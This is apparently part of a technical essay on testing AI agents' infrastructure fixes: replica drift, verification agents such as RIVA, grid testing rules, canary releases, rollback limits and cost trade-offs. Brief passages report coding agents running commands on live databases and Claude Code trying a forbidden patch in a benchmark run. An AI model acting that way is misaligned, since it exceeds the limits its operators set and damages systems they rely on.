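Failures often aren't independent, either. If the tool's password for the replica expires, every later change fails until someone notices. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each day that all 20 changes fail. The average is still 0.2 differences a day, but the chance of an exact match after 30 days is now 0.99^30, or 74 percent. The replica matches more often, but any mismatch involves at least 20 differences. This kind of drift is easier to find, because the operators only have to compare the number of changes that reached each system.

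Refreshing the replica from the live system removes the accumulated differences. The table assumes that a refresh takes half an hour, including masking customer data and refilling the caches, and that the operators run 60 tests in 30 days.

| Refresh | Chance of an exact match just before the next refresh | Time spent refreshing in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 0.25% | 0.5 hours |
| Every week | 25% | About 2 hours |
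| Every day | 82% | 15 hours |
| Before each test | Over 99% when the test starts | 30 hours |

Going from weekly to daily refreshes takes 13 more hours a month and removes most of the risk. If a script does the work, these are mainly machine hours, and refreshing before every test is practical. If an engineer has to supervise it, 30 hours is almost a working week.

Even a fresh replica becomes outdated during the test, because the operators have to keep it unchanged so that the results are comparable. The live system changes an average of 1.7 times during a two-hour test. These differences are less of a problem, since the operators can find them in the change log.

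The refresh method also matters, because rebuilding the replica from configuration files, even daily, misses settings that someone changed by hand on the live system. Refreshing can also erase the evidence of a fault, so the shop should keep its snapshot from the slow evening until it has found a fix.

### Finding the differences

Operators can look for drift by comparing each machine's actual settings with the written description of what they should be. This works well for changes made by hand, such as a port that an engineer opened during an emergency and forgot to close. It also catches failures during setup, as when a cloud service creates a server without its firewall rules but reports success. Some differences are deliberate, such as the replica's own address and its database limit of 125 connections, so operators need a list of exceptions. The comparison can't find differences in anything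 the description leaves out.

Sending the same requests to both systems and comparing the responses can reveal differences that nobody thought to list. If the replica charges £4 for a delivery and the live system charges £5, the two no longer match. Rare differences take many requests to find. If a difference affects one request in 10,000, the chance of seeing it is about 10 percent with 1,000 requests and 95 percent with 30,000.

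A replica can give the same responses as the live system but at a different speed. Operators can check for this with an A/A test, which runs the same software on both systems under the same load. ServiceLab runs A/A tests regularly to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. For about half of its services, it compares each new result with A/A tests from the previous two weeks. But both sides of ServiceLab's tests run on test machines, so its A/A tests can't reveal drift that affects both sides equally. Checking a replica's fidelity requires a live server on one side of the test.

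One of Meta's advertising services deals with part of this problem by testing three versions: the one now live, the newest one without the change, and the newest one with it. Suppose they take 20, 23 and 23 milliseconds per request, respectively. The slowdown then came from other people's changes, but comparing only the first and third versions would make the tested change look responsible. The service also needs requests recorded within the past hour for accurate results, so a recording can go out of date much faster than the machines do.

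### AI agents that look for drift

An agent could do much of the slow work of checking thousands of settings, but agents tend to accept whatever their tools report. Suppose an agent checks that a server is running by sending a message to the server's listed address. If the network has since given that address to another device, that device replies, and the agent wrongly concludes that the server is running.

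*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) uses two cooperating agents to guard against such mistakes. The verifier agent reads the written description of the system and chooses a property to check, such as whether a server can be reached. The tool generation agent writes and runs a command to check it, then adds the result to a shared history. If the verifier asks about the same property again, the tool generation agent has to use a different tool. The verifier can reach a conclusion only after a set number of different tools, K, have checked the property. Two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way. For instance, if the usual tool for reading logs is broken, an agent may still be able to open the log files directly.

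The researchers ran RIVA with an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025 and tested it on AIOpsLab, the benchmark used for *STRATUS*. They made either the tool for reading logs or the one for reading metrics fail by returning an empty answer instead of an error. They compared RIVA with ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. The table shows the share of tasks each solved.

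| Agent | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second check seems to account for most of the improvement with working tools. Abuzakuk and colleagues credit dividing the work between two agents, but the table shows that RIVA did no better than ReAct when K was 1, even though it also had two agents then. The second check didn't make the work longer, either. With K = 2 and working tools, RIVA never needed more than 17 steps, while a third of ReAct's runs reached the limit of 45. Requiring a third check ruined the results because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to examine the same thing, so the agents kept looking until they ran out of steps.

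Oddly, RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with all of them working. ReAct also became better at noticing faults when the log tool was broken, rising from 50 to 62.5 percent, apparently because it stopped reading long logs and went straight to the metrics. The exact percentages are therefore a poor measure of how harmful a broken tool is.

These scores also don't measure how well AI detects drift, because the tasks were to notice, locate or explain faults in a test cluster, not to compare a system with its description or a replica with a live system. Abuzakuk and colleagues want a benchmark closer to real deployments. Newer models would probably score higher, but an AI system that solves fewer than half of such tasks can't certify that a replica is faithful.

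The double check is still worth copying. An agent could read the shop's pool size from the settings file and also count the running server's open connections. If someone edited the file but didn't restart the server, the pool size would be 200 in the file but still 50 on the server.

### A legal duty to record differences

Power grid operators have to write down how their test systems differ from the live ones. This requirement comes from CIP-010, a mandatory North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard that covers changes to the computers that control the grid.

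The newest version, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, requires companies to test any change that alters how a security control behaves before making it on a live system in the highest risk category. A company can use a test environment that "minimizes differences with the production environment", or test on the live system in a way that minimizes harm. It must record the results and, if it used a test environment, the differences from the live system and how it accounted for them. Certain emergencies are exempt from the advance test. Companies must keep the evidence for three years.

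This version becomes mandatory on July 1, 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee the standards. Ontario's grid operator, IESO, lists the same date in its *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026). FERC, the US regulator, approved the version on March 19, 2026, in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and companies may adopt it early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order takes effect. Companies follow CIP-010-4 until they switch.

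Under CIP-010-4, the test environment has to "model" the live system's baseline configuration, a list of its operating system or firmware, other software, open network ports and security patches. It doesn't have to be an exact copy. NERC's *Implementation Guidance for Reliability Standard CIP-010-4* (2020), a non-binding draft, gives the example of a database and a web server that run on separate machines in the live system but share one in the test environment. Putting both on one machine would hide any fault in the connection between them, so the difference needs to be recorded. The guidance also mentions parts that a company may be unable to copy, such as an old controller for a wall map or the many data links to equipment in the field.

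NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains why the new version no longer requires the baseline list. Companies had to update the list within 30 days of each change, which makes less sense when software moves between machines automatically and many virtual machines start from one shared image. The list also left out important settings, such as those that keep virtual machines apart when they share hardware. Operators who use a fixed list to look for drift have the same problem.

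The rule applies to any change that affects a security control, so it would cover an AI agent's fix to a firewall. The test only has to show that the required security controls still work, so a fix could pass and still slow the system down or fail to correct the fault. The requirement to record differences takes little effort to meet, though, and would be useful well beyond the grid.

### Permanent, on-demand and borrowed replicas

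How much all this costs depends partly on whether the replica exists between tests.

| Replica | Main saving | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | No waiting for a replica to start | Idle machines and regular refreshes | Drift between tests |
| Built on demand | Machines are paid for only during use | Setup before every test | Delay during an incident, and empty caches |
| Borrowed from spare live capacity | Little or no extra hardware | Software to find machines and restart tests | The live system takes the machines back |

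A permanent replica makes sense when setup is slow, as it is for ByteDance's emulated network and Meta's data-heavy services.

Building a replica on demand suits systems that start quickly and need few tests. With one two-hour test and half an hour of setup, the shop would use each machine for 2.5 hours a day instead of 24. It would still have to maintain the setup scripts and stand-ins all year. A script that nobody has run for months may fail when the operators need it, so they should run it regularly even when there is nothing to test.

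Meta borrows much of its test capacity from temporarily spare servers, which it may reclaim at any time. It predicts when these servers will be available, and ServiceLab repeats any test that loses its machines. Long tests are the most likely to be interrupted. If there is a 10 percent chance each hour of losing the machines, a three-hour test finishes on the first attempt 73 percent of the time. Meta's cloud also updates the operating system kernel on its own schedule, so the operators have to check that borrowed machines still match.

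Spare servers are least likely to be available to borrow during an outage, when a repair agent most needs a replica. On the evening the shop's site is slow, they may all be handling traffic already. The shop could build most of its replicas on demand and borrow machines for routine checks, but it should reserve enough hardware to run one test during an outage.

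## When is a replica worth more than a cautious live trial?

Whether a replica is worth the effort depends mostly on how much damage a live trial could do before someone stops it. Suppose the shop's agent now proposes a pool of 100 connections per server, and the change passes on a replica with the scaled-down database limit. The operators would still normally apply it to two of the forty live servers first and watch for trouble. Some engineers would ask why they didn't start there, since a live trial uses the real database and real customers, and nobody has to build or refresh a copy.

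### From the replica to the live system

In a 2020 article that AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST, Amazon engineer Liguori described how the company releases changes. The article is about changes made by people, but an AI agent's fix could go through the same process.

A colleague first has to approve the change and consider whether it can be rolled back safely. After that, no one needs to look at it. An automated pipeline installs it in several test environments, including one called gamma that is as much like the live system as possible. The pipeline then starts a canary release, in which it installs the change on one live machine or container, typically serving at most 10 percent of the requests in its region, and waits for at least an hour. If errors or delays cross a set limit, the pipeline restores the previous version, often before the engineer on duty has responded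 to the alarm.

If nothing goes wrong, the pipeline updates the rest of the region, usually replacing at most a third of the machines at a time. The first region gets few requests, so a bad change affects few customers. The pipeline then waits at least 12 hours before it moves to the next region, which is busy, so customers there are likely to use every part of the new code. After that, it updates several regions at once. A typical release takes four or five working days.

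Google's *Canarying Releases* shows how a canary limits the damage. If a new version fails 20 percent of its requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, 1 percent of all requests fail. That is easy to overlook in the overall error rate, so operators have to measure the two versions separately. They also have to measure both at the same time, as with a baseline replica.

The canary and the other servers often share a database, which can hide a fault. With the shop's original pool of 200, two canary servers would have used 400 connections and the other 38 would have used 1,900. The total of 2,300 is below the limit of 5,000, so the canary would have passed, as the replica did. The rollout would still have exceeded the limit at the twenty-first server.

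### What rollback can't restore

The shop can undo a larger pool by changing one setting and restarting the servers. Undoing a change to data is harder. Suppose a fix merges duplicate customer accounts, and an hour later the operators find that it merged the wrong ones. Restoring the database from a snapshot would bring the accounts back but erase every order from that hour.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, produced the same effect in small experiments. Restoring a saved copy of a file erased text that someone else had added since, and removing a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had put in it. They set three conditions for restoring a system exactly: someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

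Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that AI agents use into five classes of reversibility and put 115 of them in the most severe class. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 became more severe. If the people who define reversibility find it this hard to rate, an operator who believes a fix is easy to undo may also be wrong, and should test that belief. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure. A replica is a good place to rehearse rollback, even for a team that otherwise relies on canaries.

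### Cheaper checks

A dry run takes little time or compute, but it only lists what a fix would do. A formal check compares the fix with written rules. The shop could have a rule that the number of servers times the pool size must not exceed the database's limit. For the original fix, 40 × 200 is 8,000, which is over the limit, so a program would have rejected it in milliseconds. The rule would have caught a fault that both the replica and the canary missed, if somebody had thought to write it.

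In *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), an AI agent can build its repairs from only seven kinds of action. A small program checks each repair before it runs and reports any broken rule to the agent, which gets up to three attempts. A repair that passes the check may still fail to fix the fault.

A mathematical proof can cover every case its assumptions allow, which no test on a replica can do, but those assumptions may be wrong. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof that data will survive a crash. The proof may rely on the disk saving data in a way that the actual disk doesn't. Operators could find this out by cutting the power to a replica with the same kind of disk.

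Shadow mode suits only components whose sole effect is their output. Google also warns about mirrored traffic when the copy and the live system share a cache. The live system may already have loaded the data that the copy requests, so the copy looks faster than it is.

| Method | What happens to the fix | Who is exposed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | A tool lists the actions without carrying them out | Nobody | Whether the actions help |
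| Formal check | A program compares the fix with written rules | Nobody | Missing rules and wrong assumptions |
| Replica | The fix runs in full on a copy | Nobody, if the copy is isolated | Effects of size, users' reactions and drift |
| Shadow mode | A new component runs on live inputs, and its outputs have no effect | Nobody directly | What would happen if people or programs used the outputs |
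| Canary release | The fix runs on a small part of the live system | Some users | Shared limits that only a wider rollout reaches |

Krentsel and Agarwal's team suggests running the cheapest checks first and the most realistic ones only on fixes that pass. If a rule check rejects 40 of 100 fixes and each replica test costs $300, testing the remaining 60 costs $18,000 instead of $30,000. This saves money only if the rule check rarely rejects good fixes.

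### The case for testing on the live system

Some engineers would put most of their effort into the canary. Majors (2018) defends testing on the live system as a serious strategy in *YES, I test in production. And so should you*. *Testing in production* argues that many systems are too large and expensive to copy. A copy of Facebook would need several data centers and as many users as the real one, behaving the same way. Even a perfect replay of yesterday's traffic can't predict what tomorrow's traffic will be.

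Majors goes further and calls time spent on test systems wasted, because engineers learn little there about how the live system behaves and get used to running dangerous commands. Majors thinks they should spend the time building guard rails for the live system instead. The point about commands is fair, given the accidents in which coding agents ran test commands on live databases.

The engineer who blogs as jensrantil adds that changes tend to pile up in a staging environment while they wait for someone's approval. If six of them go live together and something breaks, nobody knows which one caused it.

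Increment's *Center stage* replies that a staging environment can reproduce everything except users' behaviour and the amount of traffic. That is too optimistic for a system with thousands of machines, as OpenAI's outage in December 2024 showed. Still, much of the criticism concerns shared staging environments, where changes wait in a queue, and a fresh replica that holds one change avoids that problem. Majors also says that live testing doesn't excuse skimping on earlier tests, so the two sides disagree mainly about where to put the most effort.

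Few figures are available to settle the question. *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley) reports that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents. The estimate doesn't show how many of those incidents a replica would have prevented. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (Dauginis and Chen), which presents canaries as a safeguard against bad AI-written code, reports that CloudKitchens runs more than 80 percent of its service releases through one. This shows that canaries are practical for routine use, but gives little evidence of what they catch.

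### A break-even calculation

Suppose 2 percent of an agent's fixes are harmful, and each harmful fix costs $200,000 if it reaches the whole live system. A replica catches 60 percent of them, which is a little below the share that the Rutgers system caught. The average saving per fix is

0.02 × $200,000 × 0.6 = $2,400

Each test costs $300, which leaves a net benefit of $2,100 per fix. If the replica also costs $50,000 a month to maintain, it pays for itself at 24 or more fixes a month, because 50,000 / 2,100 is about 23.8.

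If the operators already use a canary that reduces the cost of a harmful fix to 5 percent, or $10,000, the replica saves only $120 per fix. Each test costs $300, so the replica loses money no matter how many fixes the agent proposes.

The result depends heavily on how well the canary works. If the canary leaves more than 12.5 percent of the harm, a replica test saves more than the $300 it costs. At 100 fixes a month, the canary would have to leave more than a third of the harm for the savings to cover the monthly cost as well.

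The saving also varies from fix to fix. If a canary can't reduce the harm from one fix in five, perhaps because those fixes delete data, and these fixes are harmful as often as the others, the average saving from testing everything on the replica is 0.2 × $2,400 + 0.8 × $120, or $576. The operators then need 182 fixes a month to break even. If they test only the fifth that a canary can't make safer, they break even with 24 such fixes a month, or 120 fixes in all, so sorting the fixes first makes the replica worthwhile for an operation with about a third fewer fixes.

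### Harm that reaches everyone at once

A canary limits harm only if the change reaches a few machines first. On December 5, 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, were gradually rolling out an urgent change to defend against a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they switched the tool off with a second change, which went through a system that updates every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

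The second change triggered an old bug. Within a minute, the change had reached the whole network, and websites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic were returning errors. The engineers reversed the change, and service returned after about 25 minutes.

The bug affected only customers who used a certain set of rules on an older version of the program that handles requests. A replica with that version and those rules could have caught it, because nearly every request would have failed at once. The change would have passed on a replica with the newer version.

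A canary would also have caught it, if the configuration system had allowed one. Cloudflare says that by May 2026 it had finished the work that would have prevented this outage, including making configuration changes safer. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that rolling out every configuration file gradually takes a lot of work and makes little sense for smaller companies. A small company might do better to test such changes on a single replica.

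Cloudflare's change was easy to reverse, so reversibility is a poor guide when harm spreads this fast. Cai and colleagues combine the two in a formula that decides whether an AI's repair may run without a person's approval:

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

Here B is the predicted spread of the harm, B_max is the largest spread among the repairs under consideration, and r is how easy the action is to undo, from 0.1 for a restart to 0.9 for returning to an earlier configuration. A repair needs a score of at least 0.6 to run automatically. But returning to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.9, so it would run even if the simulator predicted harm to every service. A separate limit on the spread would prevent this.

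### A drive on Mars

Some live trials can't be undone if they fail. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 meters on December 8, 2025, and 246 meters two days later. JPL, which operates the rover, used Anthropic's Claude models to plan the routes. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can stop the rover in time. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. With only one rover on the route, the team couldn't send part of a fleet ahead as a canary.

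Claude used images from orbit and data on the slope of the ground to choose waypoints, then wrote the driving commands. Before sending them, JPL ran the commands through a "digital twin" of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. Engineers also reviewed the routes and made small changes. At one narrow passage, pictures from the ground that Claude hadn't seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides, so the engineers divided the route more precisely there.

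Both drives succeeded, but two successes can't show how reliable the method is. The digital twin was only software, with no matching hardware to test on real sand. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports using the twin to find a mistake, and the one correction they describe came from people who had better images. Even so, they could only test before the drive, because they could have lost the rover in a live trial.

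### When the live system is the better test

Microsoft researchers describe almost the opposite situation in *SIGMA* (2025). They ran a cluster of 2,144 AI accelerators (chips that do the same work as GPUs). The accelerators were a new type that often failed in undocumented ways. A single training job could use 2,048 of them, and because they work in step, one faulty server can slow or stop the whole job.

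When a fault doesn't match any known pattern, three AI agents look for the node responsible. The first suggests a cause. The second writes code to compare each node's measurements with those of the other nodes and with its own past. The third decides whether the evidence clearly identifies one node or the search should continue. The system treats their answer as a hypothesis and tests it on the live cluster by isolating the node and checking whether the job recovers.

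A replica would be a poor choice here. It would need about 2,000 more accelerators and probably wouldn't reproduce the fault, which may exist only in one particular piece of hardware. A wrong guess on the live cluster would do little harm by comparison. The cluster has 96 more accelerators than the largest job needs, so a healthy node can be out of service for a few hours. A node also has to pass a set of tests before it rejoins.

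The live test can mislead, though, because the system restarts the job on other nodes, and the restart itself may fix the problem, as with the shop's connection pool. Returning the node to see whether the fault comes back would give better evidence, but it could interrupt the job again.

Average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours in March 2025 to about ten minutes in July. Most of the drop came in April, when the researchers introduced automatic rules for known faults, so it doesn't measure the agents' accuracy. The researchers don't report how often the agents picked the right node.

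### Choosing for a particular fix

During an outage, the delay from a test can cost more than running the test. Suppose the fault costs the shop $1,000 a minute and a replica test takes half an hour. The delay costs $30,000, so even without a canary, the test is worthwhile only if the chance that the fix is harmful exceeds about 25 percent. For urgent changes, Amazon keeps every step but shortens the waiting times, and its most senior engineers must review the change first.

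Trying fixes one after another on the live system takes time too. In one run of *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for operations agents, Claude Code found the faulty service but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before it restored the earlier version, too late for the repair to count. With several replicas, it could have tested these ideas side by side. Often the quickest safe choice is to undo the most recent change, since the earlier version has already run on the live system, and then test a permanent repair on a replica without time pressure.

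If nobody is available to approve a fix, the agent needs stricter limits. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that can take only reversible actions on its own and must write a script to undo each one. It also tries every action on a digital twin first, because even a reversible action, such as isolating the only server that looks up network addresses, can cut everyone off.

| Condition | Favours a replica | Favours a live trial |
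|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The fix deletes data, sends something outside or could destroy equipment | Operators have tested the rollback |
| Speed of harm | The change reaches every machine before anyone can react | Harm builds up slowly on a few machines |
| Urgency | The service still works, or a temporary measure holds | Each minute of delay is expensive |
| Number of fixes | Many fixes share the fixed costs | Fixes are rare and a replica has high fixed costs |
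| Cost of a copy | A snapshot or database branch is enough | The fault needs the full system or one particular machine |

A cheap copy can make a replica worthwhile even alongside a good canary. If the shop can rent a database branch for $50 a test, with no monthly cost, the branch pays for itself from the first fix because it saves $120. For the pool of 100, the shop could reasonably skip the replica, use the rule to check the total number of connections, and start with two live servers. A fix that deletes duplicate orders should go to a branch first, even if the shop makes only one such fix a year.
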